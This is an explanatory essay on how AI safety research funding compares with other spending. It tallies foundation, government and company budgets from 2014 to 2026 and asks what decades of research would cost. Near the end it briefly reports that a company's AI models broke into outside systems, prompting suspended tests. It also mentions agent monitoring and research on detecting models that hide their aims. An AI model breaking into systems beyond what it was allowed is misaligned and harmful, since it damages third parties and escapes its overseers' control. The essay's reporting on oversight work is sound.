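# How AI Safety Research Funding Compares with Other Global Spending, and What It Would Cost to Fund Decades of Work

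## The argument and its three claims

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes trying to make systems pursue the goals their makers intend (alignment), working out what happens inside them (interpretability) and testing them for dangerous abilities (evaluation). Since the 2010s, people in and around the field have pointed out how little money it gets, usually by comparing its budget with something far larger, such as world economic output, US military spending or the cost of building AI itself. This comparison leads easily to the claims that a modest sum could pay for decades of basic research and that somebody should provide it.

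A lot depends on which research the money funds. In *Superintelligence alignment as the world's top research priority*, a set of slides from his time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, Andrew Critch sorted research agendas by how soon he guessed they would matter. His example at the near end, five years out, was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues. This is applied safety research on foreseeable failures in products such as self-driving cars and personal assistants. At the far end, fifteen years out, he put the *Agent Foundations* agenda of Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, which calls for new theory that extends probability theory, game theory and decision theory. This is foundational research, which addresses basic questions of theory or method that aren't specific to any one product or model.

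Capability research, by contrast, is work to make AI systems more powerful. Critch's example is leading teams' effort to beat intelligence benchmarks, which they need to do to attract talent. He added that every researcher-hour a team moves to alignment reduces its competitive edge. Safety and capability research also compete for computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) asks whether extra computing power for safety should come out of capability research or out of the service that paying customers get.

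### Three claims that travel together

The argument for funding decades of safety work contains three claims, and people often make all three in one breath.

- The size claim: spending on AI safety research is small. This is a measurement. It needs a count of the money and something to compare it with.
- The cost claim: a modest budget could sustain decades of foundational research. This is a costing. It needs salaries, numbers of people, a number of years and the price of computing.
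- The value claim: the money would be well spent. This is a judgement of value. It needs a view of how likely the harm is, how far research would lower that likelihood, and what else the same money could do.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose safety spending is a tiny share of world output, but useful research needs the largest AI models and the data centres that run them. Then the size claim is true and the cost claim is false. Or suppose total safety spending grows a hundredfold, nearly all of it for testing commercial products. The size claim would then be false, but the cost claim could still be true, because employing a dozen theorists would cost the same as before.

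The value claim is independent of the other two. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people will know more about the problem later and resources spent now won't be available then. He could accept every figure about how small and cheap the field was and still hold this view. Conversely, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justifiable, depending on how well the spending works. Anyone who accepts that result accepts the value claim even for a very expensive programme.

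A field's small budget suggests that more funding would be valuable only if we assume that funders pick the best projects first. In that case, good projects are probably still waiting for money. But a field can also be small because few people know how to do useful work in it, and then the next grant goes to a poor project. The size of the budget doesn't show which situation the field is in.

### Where the argument comes from

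The best-known version of the size claim is a 2017 blog post by Critch, *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI alignment*. He asks the reader to look at Earth from outside and notice that humans are about to replace themselves as the most intelligent agents on the planet. He then asks whether it would seem unreasonable for them to spend 1 percent of their effort, or 0.1 percent, on reasoning about that transition.

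He puts world GDP at about $75 trillion and annual spending on alignment research, in preparation for human-level AI, at about $9 million. Of that, $5 million went to technical research, across 24 projects with a median annual budget of $100,000. The other $4 million went to related efforts such as recruitment and qualitative studies (he counts his own post among these), across 20 projects with a median of $57,000. The total is 0.000012 percent of world GDP, which gives the post its title. Even his lower figure of 0.1 percent would have come to $75 billion a year, more than 8,000 times the actual sum.

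The average technical project had a little over $200,000, about twice the median, so a few larger groups held much of the money and the typical project could pay for roughly one person. Critch thought the $9 million figure was generous because he had tallied it from a database, borrowed from Sebastian Farquhar of the Global Priorities Project, that used a much broader definition of alignment research than his own.

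He predicted that spending would at least double in the next one to two years, and said he was underwhelmed. He cautioned that moving to a reasonable level of effort is "not trivial" and that he was not proposing to spend money on the problem without direction. (The printed sentence has an extra "not", but the context makes his meaning clear.) He claimed that society was nowhere near acting sanely in anticipation of human-level AI, and that those who knew this had to keep saying it.

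The post makes a strong case on size but has very little on the other two claims. It doesn't estimate what a research programme would cost, and its case for value rests on the reader's sense that 0.1 percent would not be too much. The slides rely on the same intuition. In them, Critch imagines a credible message from beings far smarter than humans, whose travel experiment has a 50 percent chance of bringing them to Earth within 30 years. He asks whether 1, 10 or 90 percent of the world's greatest minds should prepare. He then replaces the aliens with AI, for which he reports that experts gave similar odds over a similar period. The comparison is a good way to show that near-zero is a strange answer, but it doesn't help readers choose among 1, 10 and 90 percent or show that those minds would find anything useful to do.

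The 2017 share is also out of date. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee's later appeal for signatures, puts worldwide safety funding at $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion, or 11 to 22 times Critch's total. Its main comparison is between an American military budget of $800 billion and $0.1 billion for AI safety, a ratio of 8,000 to one, but the first figure is national and the second is global. The letter's notes put the budget of the US government's AI Safety Institute at $10 million, and against that institute alone the ratio would be 80,000 to one. The mismatch weakens the letter's case here, but mixing national and global figures could as easily strengthen it in other comparisons.

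### The missing costing

An early text that makes the cost claim outright is harder to find, though the early requests were small. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander surveyed the views of prominent researchers and found that the so-called sceptics and believers were asking for nearly the same thing. Both wanted "a couple of bright people" to start on preliminary aspects of the problem, without panic or a ban on AI research. He did not specify a sum of money or a number of years.

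An older post on the forum LessWrong does have a budget in it. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* dates from when MIRI still went by the name of the Singularity Institute, and came out of an evening's brainstorming at a workshop. The model is deliberately crude. One researcher, picked at random from all AI researchers, has the key insight that produces an advanced AI, and humanity survives if and only if that researcher takes safety seriously. A hundred good papers in the right journals would win over the 30 percent of researchers who are unconvinced but open to persuasion. Each paper takes one graduate-student year, at about $100,000 with overheads, so the whole campaign costs $10 million. With a 10 percent risk from AI, the reduction in risk per dollar is

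0.1 × 0.3 ÷ (100 × $100,000) = 3 × 10⁻⁹.

Multiplied by the roughly 7 billion people then alive, that makes 21 expected lives per dollar. (The post has "a little over two", which is an arithmetical slip by a factor of ten.)

The author was "instantly suspicious" of so large a result, and commenters gave reasons to doubt it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, objected that researchers who worry about safety don't necessarily know how to build a safe system. If they quit, someone else builds the dangerous system a little later, so persuading them only buys time. Another commenter noted that reckless projects are more likely to finish first, so the model's random draw is too optimistic about safety. The author agreed that the model overestimates, though not by orders of magnitude. The figure of 21 lives deserves very little weight because it depends entirely on a link between papers and survival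 that the model assumes. The $10 million figure is more reliable, as a rough price for a hundred papers by graduate students.

None of the three sources gives the cost of decades of work. The LessWrong post gives the cost of one batch of papers, Critch counts one year of spending, and Alexander's essay has no budget. Thirty years at Critch's $9 million a year would come to $270 million, before inflation or interest. That sum would keep the field at its 2017 size, but the calculation doesn't show whether 44 small projects are enough for the problem.

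### A dispute about value alone

By 2015 critics were attacking the value claim on its own. Alexander's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes the journalist Dylan Matthews, who criticized the argument that the future could hold about 10⁵² human lives, so that even a minute reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs any other good deed. Matthews wrote that giving $1,000 to MIRI might lower the chance of catastrophe by 10⁻¹⁷, which would make it a brilliant donation, or by a number with dozens more zeros after the decimal point, which would make it worthless. He argued that nobody can tell which, because the probabilities are "literally just made up".

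Alexander replied that people can tell. He put Matthews's smaller number at 10⁻⁶⁶ and, to illustrate it, described an event with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵. In the second before a researcher switches on a dangerous AI, a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb all strike him. A newspaper then lands on him reporting a tied election between Trump and Sanders, and the lottery numbers printed on it match his ticket, giving him his second win in a row. No honest estimate of a donation's effect is smaller than that. Alexander also pointed out that the AI risk movement mostly doesn't rest its case on tiny probabilities of vast payoffs.

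The reply works against 10⁻⁶⁶, but it leaves open a huge range of probabilities, some of which would justify the donation and some of which wouldn't. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (an OOM is an order of magnitude, a factor of ten), notes that the charities GiveWell recommends save a life for about $5,000. At that price, $1,000 saves a fifth of a life. To save as many of the 8 billion people now alive in expectation, $1,000 of safety research would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by one in 40 billion. Matthews's 10⁻¹⁷ is 2.5 million times too small, and the donation is "brilliant" at those odds only if the donor also counts the 10⁵² people who might live later. The LessWrong model's figure is about 120,000 times larger than it needs to be. Both numbers are made up and neither is absurd on its face, yet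 they lead to opposite conclusions about the same donation, and knowing the size of the safety budget can't settle which is nearer the truth.

### Three distinctions that change the answer

Nine million dollars a year is a flow, an amount per unit of time, while the $10 million for a hundred papers is a stock, a sum paid once. The two are easy to confuse when the subject is decades of work. Thirty years at $9 million a year is $270 million, and comparing that total with a single year of world GDP makes safety spending look thirty times larger than it is. Hanson's objection also depends on this distinction, since a donor with a stock of money can choose when to spend it.

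Safety funding can rise while its ratio to capability spending falls. If a safety budget grows from $10 million to $20 million while capability spending grows from $1 billion to $4 billion, safety researchers have twice the money, but the ratio drops from 1 percent to half a percent. The claim about cost needs dollar amounts because salaries are paid out of them. The ratio matters more if safety work has to keep pace with increasingly powerful systems.

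Average cost-effectiveness is what a field has achieved per dollar so far, and marginal cost-effectiveness is what it would achieve with the next dollar. If $10 million has produced 100 good papers, the average cost is $100,000 a paper. If the best people already have grants, another $1 million might produce only two more, at $500,000 each. The LessWrong post has "marginal" in its title but calculates an average, dividing the effect of all hundred papers by their total cost. It can treat the two as equal only because its author believed the field was "very far from the realm of diminishing returns". The same difficulty arises with computing power. In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, adding dedicated computing power produces relatively little extra safety progress when much of that progress happens without it.

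The calculation starts with external safety funding from foundations, donors and governments, then adds the safety work that AI companies pay for themselves, which doesn't appear in counts of grants. Both figures are needed to compare safety funding with AI investment and other world spending, so that comparison comes next, followed by the cost of decades of foundational research. The value claim takes two steps, first estimating how much spending the risk would justify and then asking whether more money would buy more safety. The last step is to ask what the comparison supports.

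## Counting the money given for safety research

Nobody publishes an official total for external safety funding. Anyone who wants one has to add up the funders' accounts, and two careful people can add up the same year and come out a factor of two apart. A count that others can check goes through five steps:

1. Fix the definition. Research on making advanced AI safe is the core, but many funders also pay for policy work, training, biosecurity or advocacy. The count has to include or exclude each of these openly.
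2. List the funders, governments included.
3. Take the money that grantees spent in the year, not what funders pledged. Where only commitments are on record, label them as commitments.
4. Subtract regrants, the sums that one funder passes to another before they reach a researcher.
5. State a range, because the first four steps never yield one exact number.

The definition of safety research can change the total more than any other factor. One rough estimate of what universities added to AI safety in 2023 ranges from $220,000 to $64 million. The low end counts only academics connected with effective altruism, the movement that supplied most of the field's early donors, while the high end includes other academics too. In 2022, UK Research and Innovation, a British public funder, announced £117 million (about $150 million) for doctoral training in AI. Responsible and trustworthy AI was one of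 several priorities, alongside health, defence and the creative industries. Counting the whole grant as safety funding would add more to the total than the field's usual funders gave in all of 2024.

The amount pledged can differ from the amount spent, most visibly when a funder collapses. The FTX Future Fund, a charity tied to a cryptocurrency exchange, awarded an estimated $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. The exchange went bankrupt that November, and recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, received a cryptocurrency gift nominally worth $665 million in 2021. The grant programmes it announced in 2024 totalled about $5 million.

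Regrants are a smaller problem but easy to miss. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, gave about $4.3 million to AI safety in 2023 and received $3.1 million that year from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the field's largest donor. Adding the two funders' totals counts up to $3.1 million twice. Listing grantees alongside funders also causes double counting. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI got its 2025 commitments from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. Most of that $30 million is already in any list that includes those funders.

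### The early counts

Sebastian Farquhar, who lent Critch the database behind the $9 million, published his own count in February 2017 as a guest post, AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The post gives totals of $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016. It also forecasts $10.5 million for 2017, which Farquhar called a very loose guess. Critch's own sum of $9 million falls between the last two figures. In 2014 nearly all the work took place at MIRI and at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, but by 2016 more than 50 organizations had a safety programme.

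Farquhar tried to count money in the year the work happened. For example, FLI awarded a round of grants in 2015, and he assumed that recipients spent none of the money that year, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. Counting by date of award would have put the whole round into 2015 and shrunk the growth he found in 2016.

Farquhar left out near-term AI policy, as well as research on verification, auditing and transparency by people who did it for other reasons. His forecast also omitted a centre that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was about to open and FLI's next round of grants. He did include safety researchers at companies, whom counts of external funding exclude, at roughly $300,000 each with overheads and computing. DeepMind had three or four of them at the end of 2016, which comes to about $1 million a year. He warned that this part of the count can mislead.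 When a researcher leaves a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI, the cost in his model rises about tenfold, but the value of the work may not rise as much.

The next estimates are rougher. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. According to public grant records, Open Philanthropy gave $46 million in 2023 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million. These two funders and LTFF together gave about $77 million, after removing overlap.

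These figures show fast growth, but they are hard to compare from year to year. Open Philanthropy often paid for several years of work with one grant, such as the $11 million it gave a university centre in 2021 to cover five years. Totals counted by award date rise and fall with such grants, even if researchers spend the money at a steady pace.

### Several answers for 2024

Two totals for 2024, both from an online discussion of an overview of the field's funding, differ by about $78 million. A commenter projected $189 million by listing each source and guessing its budget. The overview's author later went through the year's grant data and, in January 2025, arrived at $111.2 million.

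Most of the gap comes from what the two tallies counted. The commenter included $30 million for AI companies' own safety work and $20 million for a British government taskforce, and the later table includes neither. FLI accounts for another $25 million. The commenter's figure of $30 million a year assumed that FLI could turn its cryptocurrency into $300 million and give the money away evenly over ten years, though the commenter doubted that it would manage this. FLI announced about $5 million. Open Philanthropy's recorded grants were $16 million below the projection, and SFF's were $7 million below the commenter's figure for Tallinn. The later table also includes about $13 million from two grant schemes that the commenter left out, which narrows the gap. These were OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the AI Safety Fund, which several AI companies had announced together.

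The OpenAI scheme is a borderline case because its $9.9 million went to researchers outside the company but came from the company's budget. If only money from foundations, donors and governments counts, the 2024 total drops to about $101 million.

A much larger correction came later from the main funder itself. The 2024 table lists $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people and giving them places to work and meet) at $168 million, more than two and a half times as much. Using that figure raises the table's total to about $216 million, which is higher than the projection that had looked too generous.

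The difference probably comes partly from grants that Coefficient doesn't publish and partly from a wider definition, since the table includes only work on risks from advanced AI. Coefficient doesn't break its figure down, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from each. The defensible range for 2024 is therefore $100 million to $220 million, and nearly all of that spread depends on which source is used for a single funder.

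### The funders of 2025 and 2026

A list of funders from August 2026 has eleven entries, with figures that are often best guesses from public information. Without correcting for overlaps, the figures add up to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Three entries make up nearly nine tenths of the 2026 total: Coefficient Giving ($1 billion), the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy ($350 million) and the OpenAI Foundation ($250 million). Their 2025 figures were $400 million, $60 million and zero.

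The $400 million figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is the sum of the published grants from two of its funds, one for AI and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks. Coefficient itself reports $351 million. The published grants exceed its own figure for 2025 but fell far short of it for 2024, so the two counts must cover different things. The second fund can pay for work outside AI, and Coefficient's own total may omit some policy grants. Coefficient counts biosecurity grants separately, at $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026, and they don't belong in a count of AI safety research.

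All of these figures are commitments, and some cover several years. Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organization under Geoffrey Irving. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that Resolution had nearly 30 staff a few months after it started. The grant comes to over $5 million per person, so it should last well beyond the year it was awarded, even with heavy computing bills.

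As a rough correction, suppose grantees spend half of each Coefficient commitment in the year of the award and half in the next. Spending in 2025 would then be half of $168 million plus half of $351 million, or about $260 million. In 2026 it would be half of $351 million plus half of $1 billion, or about $675 million. If grantees instead spread the money evenly over three years, the 2026 figure falls to about $505 million. On these assumptions, commitments exceed spending by about 35 percent in 2025 and by 48 to 98 percent in 2026, because some of the money committed each year pays for later work.

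Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors, so its totals count money it has directed, only part of which is its own. It reported over $50 million for 2025, for projects that reduce catastrophic and existential risks generally, and a staff member later put the figure at over $60 million. The estimate of about $350 million for 2026 is an extrapolation that doubles the increase in the running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. This estimate would be too high if the first half of the year included a few very large gifts, or too low if new donors give in the second half.

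According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, the fund raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organizations. Counting the money raised instead of the money paid out would overstate the fund's grants by 80 percent. The recipients' work included communications and advocacy as well as research, so a narrow definition of safety research would bring the total below $11.1 million.

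The list's figure of zero for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is about right for safety research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the foundation's total grants for 2025 at about $41 million, but the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) shows that $40.5 million of that went to 208 community organizations across the United States.

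The list's $250 million for 2026 is a guess that starts from about $130 million in grants. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was working to finalize grants worth more than $130 million. The programme's four parts are biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Only model safety clearly fits the definition of AI safety research. If each part got an equal share, model safety would receive about $33 million of the $130 million, or about $63 million of the $250 million. The foundation hasn't published the actual split.

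The smaller entries bring in the other kinds of error:

- Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million in 2025 and plans $100 million for 2026. It also supports animal welfare and democracy, and the plan doesn't clearly set AI safety apart from them.
- SFF gave about $35 million in 2025 and plans $20 million to $40 million for 2026. Tallinn's priorities include limits on AI development, such as liability laws and off-switches, so part of this is policy work.
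- Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave $10 million through a programme on the science of AI safety. The $20 million for 2026 is an estimate.
- Lightcone Commons, a new grant process, expects to give $20 million, some of it from Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz (whose fortune also stands behind Coefficient) and LTFF. Those sums may appear in other rows as well.
- AISTOF, a fund with several donors, raised $30 million over three years. The list turns this into $10 million a year, although the fund hasn't reported what it paid out.
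- Manifund, an open funding platform, moved about $6 million in 2025, partly for other funders such as AISTOF. LTFF stands at about $3 million, and BlueDot Impact, a training organization that Coefficient supports, hopes to give $4 million in 2026.

Double counting among the small funds could inflate the $554 million total by at most $19 million, or about 3 percent, even if every dollar from AISTOF, Manifund and LTFF in 2025 had come from another row. Overlap among the advisers could matter more. In *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring appeal from the spring of 2026, Coefficient's staff expected to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, plus more from dozens of other funders they advise. If one of those funders also reports its own grants, or takes advice from Longview too, the same money could be counted twice, and nobody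 has published the accounts needed to check.

The list also leaves out some funding. It omits the AI Safety Fund, for which the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 recipients. It omits the more than $1 million that Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) records for projects on the risks of frontier AI. It also omits the Astralis Foundation, whose *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers around $10 million, in collaboration with Macroscopic, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Much of that work is policy, and a new row for Astralis might double-count money already listed under Macroscopic.

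### How much of the 2026 money has arrived

Coefficient Giving forecast that it would commit over $1 billion in 2026. That looks sound, since it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its staff say their own time is the main limit on growth. These figures don't show whether the field can use the money well.

The OpenAI Foundation has also moved quickly, but most of its activity is of little help in estimating funding for safety research. In early December, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news brief, reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. Both figures cover all the foundation's causes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) described more than $125 million in foundation grants for biological and medical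 datasets, and another $100 million went to an earlier life-sciences programme. At the start of October, the AI Resilience entry on the foundation's home page still linked to Zaremba's essay about its aims.

The main constraint on the smaller funds is timing. SFF planned to announce its recommendations between September and November. Lightcone Commons intends to run four rounds a year, but it scheduled the results of the first for 23 October, so researchers can spend little of its $20 million before 2027.

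A cautious estimate of the 2026 total is about $1.3 billion, compared with $1.8 billion for the full list. It includes Coefficient's $1 billion, the $177 million that Longview had directed by June, a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million, SFF's lower figure of $20 million, and Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences at their 2025 levels. It excludes the regranting funds. For 2025, the same approach gives about $0.48 billion, compared with $0.55 billion, using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million and Longview's earlier figure of $50 million. All four totals consist mainly of commitments, and the amount that researchers spend each year is lower.

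### Government money

Britain has made several of the larger public commitments. In April 2023 its government announced £100 million (about $125 million) for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. The government did not specify how many years the money would cover, so the commenter's projection for 2024 included only $20 million of it. The taskforce was also responsible for international coordination and regulation, so part of the money is not research funding.

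The institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, in July 2025 with £15 million (about $20 million). Its partners included the Canadian government's safety institute, Schmidt Sciences and AI companies, so the £15 million isn't all British public money, and some of Schmidt's money could be counted twice. ARIA, a separate agency for high-risk research, has set aside £59 million (about $75 million) over several years for Safeguarded AI, a programme that seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. If all these British commitments last two to five years, they come to $44 million to $110 million a year.

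In the United States, the National Science Foundation announced $10 million for each of 2023 and 2024 for research on safe learning systems. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million, so the government's share was $7.5 million a year. Adding the two funders' full totals together would count that $5 million twice. Canada committed C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year, to its AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024. The European Union funds work on trustworthy AI through Horizon Europe, its general research programme, where safety research in the narrow sense is hard to separate from the rest.

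China is nearly absent from these counts. Independent safety groups there have "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. The country has 539 billionaires, but its charity law puts philanthropy under the leadership of the Communist Party, and the rules make it hard to fund independent organizations. Safety work therefore depends largely on the state. Foundation totals miss little Chinese money, but a complete government total would have to include Chinese state spending, and there is no comparable figure for it.

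The table puts the main figures in order. Rows for the same year often overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

| Year | Money counted | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Whole field, companies included (AI Impacts) | $1.75 million | Spent |
| 2015 | Same | $3.28 million | Spent |
| 2016 | Same | $6.56 million | Spent |
| 2017 | Same | $10.5 million | Forecast |
| 2017 | Critch's tally | $9 million | Spent (estimate) |
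| 2019 | Effective altruist funders | About $40 million | Spent (estimate) |
| 2023 | Three largest funders in public grant records | About $77 million | Committed |
| 2023 | UK taskforce, number of years not fixed | £100 million | Committed |
| 2023–2024 | US National Science Foundation, without Open Philanthropy's share | $7.5 million a year | Committed |
| 2024 | Main funders in public grant records | $111 million | Committed |
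| 2024 | Same, with Coefficient's own figure | $216 million | Committed |
| 2024 | ARIA's Safeguarded AI, several years | £59 million | Committed |
| 2024 | Canadian AI Safety Institute, five years | C$50 million | Committed |
| 2025 | Coefficient alone (Coefficient Giving) | $351 million | Committed |
| 2025 | Foundations and donors | $0.48–0.55 billion | Committed |
| 2025 | Alignment Project at launch | £15 million | Committed |
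| August 2026 | Coefficient alone (Coefficient Giving) | $352 million | Committed |
| 2026 | Foundations and donors | $1.3–1.8 billion | Forecast |

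## Counting safety work inside AI companies

Safety work that AI companies pay for themselves is the largest unknown in the calculation. Foundations publish many of their grants, but companies don't publish their safety budgets. The commenter who projected the field's spending for 2024 guessed $30 million for all companies together. Figures Anthropic has since released suggest that its safety research used roughly ten times that much in computing power alone in the first half of 2026.

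Even a company willing to publish its safety budget would have trouble calculating it, because much of the work makes a model both safer and easier to sell. A chatbot that reliably follows instructions is less likely to do harm and more likely to keep its customers. The same staff and chips also serve both purposes. Anthropic's draft prospectus gives no figure for safety research spending, according to an Indian Express report that drew on Reuters' review of the document. In the draft, Anthropic warns investors that safety research has unclear returns and competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

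Anthropic filed the public version on 26 October 2026. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan, uses it for figures on computing costs and quotes its statement that the company assesses computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". For safety's share, the paper uses a one-week sample from a blog post, which suggests that the public version has no safety total either.

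### A test for borderline work

A workable test has two parts. First, if a company would do just as much of the work even if it cared only about sales, the work is product development, however much safer it makes the product. Second, any remaining work is safety research if it produces new knowledge about preventing serious harm from advanced AI. Running a protection that somebody has already designed is also a safety cost, but it should be counted separately from research.

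Four kinds of work show how the test sorts borderline cases:

- Training from human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and the company trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Customers want this, so routine training of this sort doesn't count. Experiments on supervising a model whose work is too hard for people to rate do count.
- Product filters: these are programs that screen requests and answers, for example for help with weapons. Running them is an operating cost that grows with the number of customers. Research on filters that can withstand determined attackers counts if the aim is to prevent serious harm.
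- Security: a company has commercial reasons to stop thieves from copying its models, and most of this work applies known methods. It belongs on its own line, even when the fear of dangerous misuse pushes the company to spend more than its rivals.
- Interpretability: research on detecting whether a model is hiding its aims counts. A study of the model's internals that mainly helps engineers train it more cheaply doesn't count, even if the same team does both.

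The question about sales is the weak point, because outsiders can't observe what a company would have done with different motives, and its own staff have reason to answer generously. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) addresses a similar problem. Westover and Sheffield want a definition of capability work that lawmakers or companies could use to limit it, and they expect companies to relabel their activities to escape the limit. To counter this, they count doubtful cases as capability work. They also treat work that needs little computing power as negligible.

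Counting doubtful cases as capability work is a good rule for a budget too, because it gives a cautious lower figure for safety spending. Ignoring work that needs little computing power makes sense for a limit on chips, but it would distort a count of money because theorists who use almost no computing power still draw salaries.

How a count classifies mixed work, which serves both safety and capability, can matter more than any other choice. Suppose a company spends $60 million on work that is clearly safety research, $140 million on mixed work and $800 million on work that is clearly capability work. Its safety share is 6 percent if mixed work counts as capability and 20 percent if it counts as safety.

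### What Anthropic has disclosed

The most useful company figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of 17 September 2026 that covers how the company allocates computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the allocation figures are from the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety work received about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research and development that week, and about 12 percent of the computing power for research driven by AI itself.

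Safety work here includes alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Soni reports in Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted computing power as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. This is why the company called its figures conservative. The figures still depend on staff or software having labelled each job correctly, and Gan describes the labels as best-effort.

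The 12 percent is safety's share of AI-driven research, not an upper estimate of its share of all research. If AI-driven research is part of all research, the rest must have had a safety share below 6 percent. For example, if AI-driven research used a quarter of the computing power, the remaining three quarters had a safety share of 4 percent. AI-driven research also can't have used more than about half of the computing power, because safety's share of the rest would then be negative.

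News reports have already blurred these figures. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that 6 to 12 percent of the company's computing resources went toward safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. A reader could take this as a share of all computing power, including the part that serves customers. The word "monitoring" also suggests an activity other than safety research. Anthropic monitors its agents on a large scale. About 30,000 were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August, and software screened every action before an agent could carry it out. Under the test above, running that screening is a safety cost, and developing better screening methods is safety research.

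One week is a short sample, and a single large training run or a round of evaluations before a release could shift the split considerably. Anthropic also expects its numbers to change if companies agree to slow down together. It plans to publish the measurements regularly, and a year of weekly figures would be far more informative than the first week's alone.

### Turning the share into dollars

The Indian Express, in its report on the public filing, gives Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026 as $8.95 billion. According to Gan, the filing implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of this spending, so at least 73 percent went elsewhere. Combining these figures with the 6 percent share gives

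$8.95 billion × 0.73 × 0.06 ≈ $0.39 billion

in six months. This is about three quarters of what foundations and donors committed to safety in the whole of 2025, and it covers one company and no salaries. The calculation makes five assumptions:

1. All computing power outside paying customers went to research and development. In fact the 73 percent also includes free users and the company's internal use. An estimate for 2025 that Gan cites puts research at about 60 percent of Anthropic's computing costs, and with that share the result falls to $0.32 billion.
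2. The week in July is typical of January to June. It falls outside the half-year altogether.
3. An hour of computing costs the same whatever its use. If safety researchers mostly get older chips, or capacity that would otherwise sit idle, their 6 percent costs less than 6 percent of the money.
4. The labels are right. If mixed work is common, a more generous rule could raise the result several times over.
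5. The expenses in the accounts match the computing power that the company used in the period. Some of the money may have paid for capacity that stood idle.

The sum also leaves out staff costs. Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion and operating loss of $693 million imply about $17 billion in operating costs, so about $8 billion went to things other than computing. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the filing closely, puts the headcount at about 5,300. As an illustration with invented numbers, 300 safety employees at a full cost of $1 million a year each would add $150 million in six months. The evidence supports only a rough figure of a few hundred million dollars for the half-year.

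Some safety costs won't appear in any budget, however well it is labeled. Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protections against theft, The Indian Express reported, and the company suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training after its models broke into outside systems. The company gives up sales and progress during such delays. The loss can be large, but it doesn't fund any research. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the dangers and the company's willingness to bear costs for safety. The company has a motive to play these down in a prospectus, which is written for investors, and a motive to look careful in a blog post for the public.

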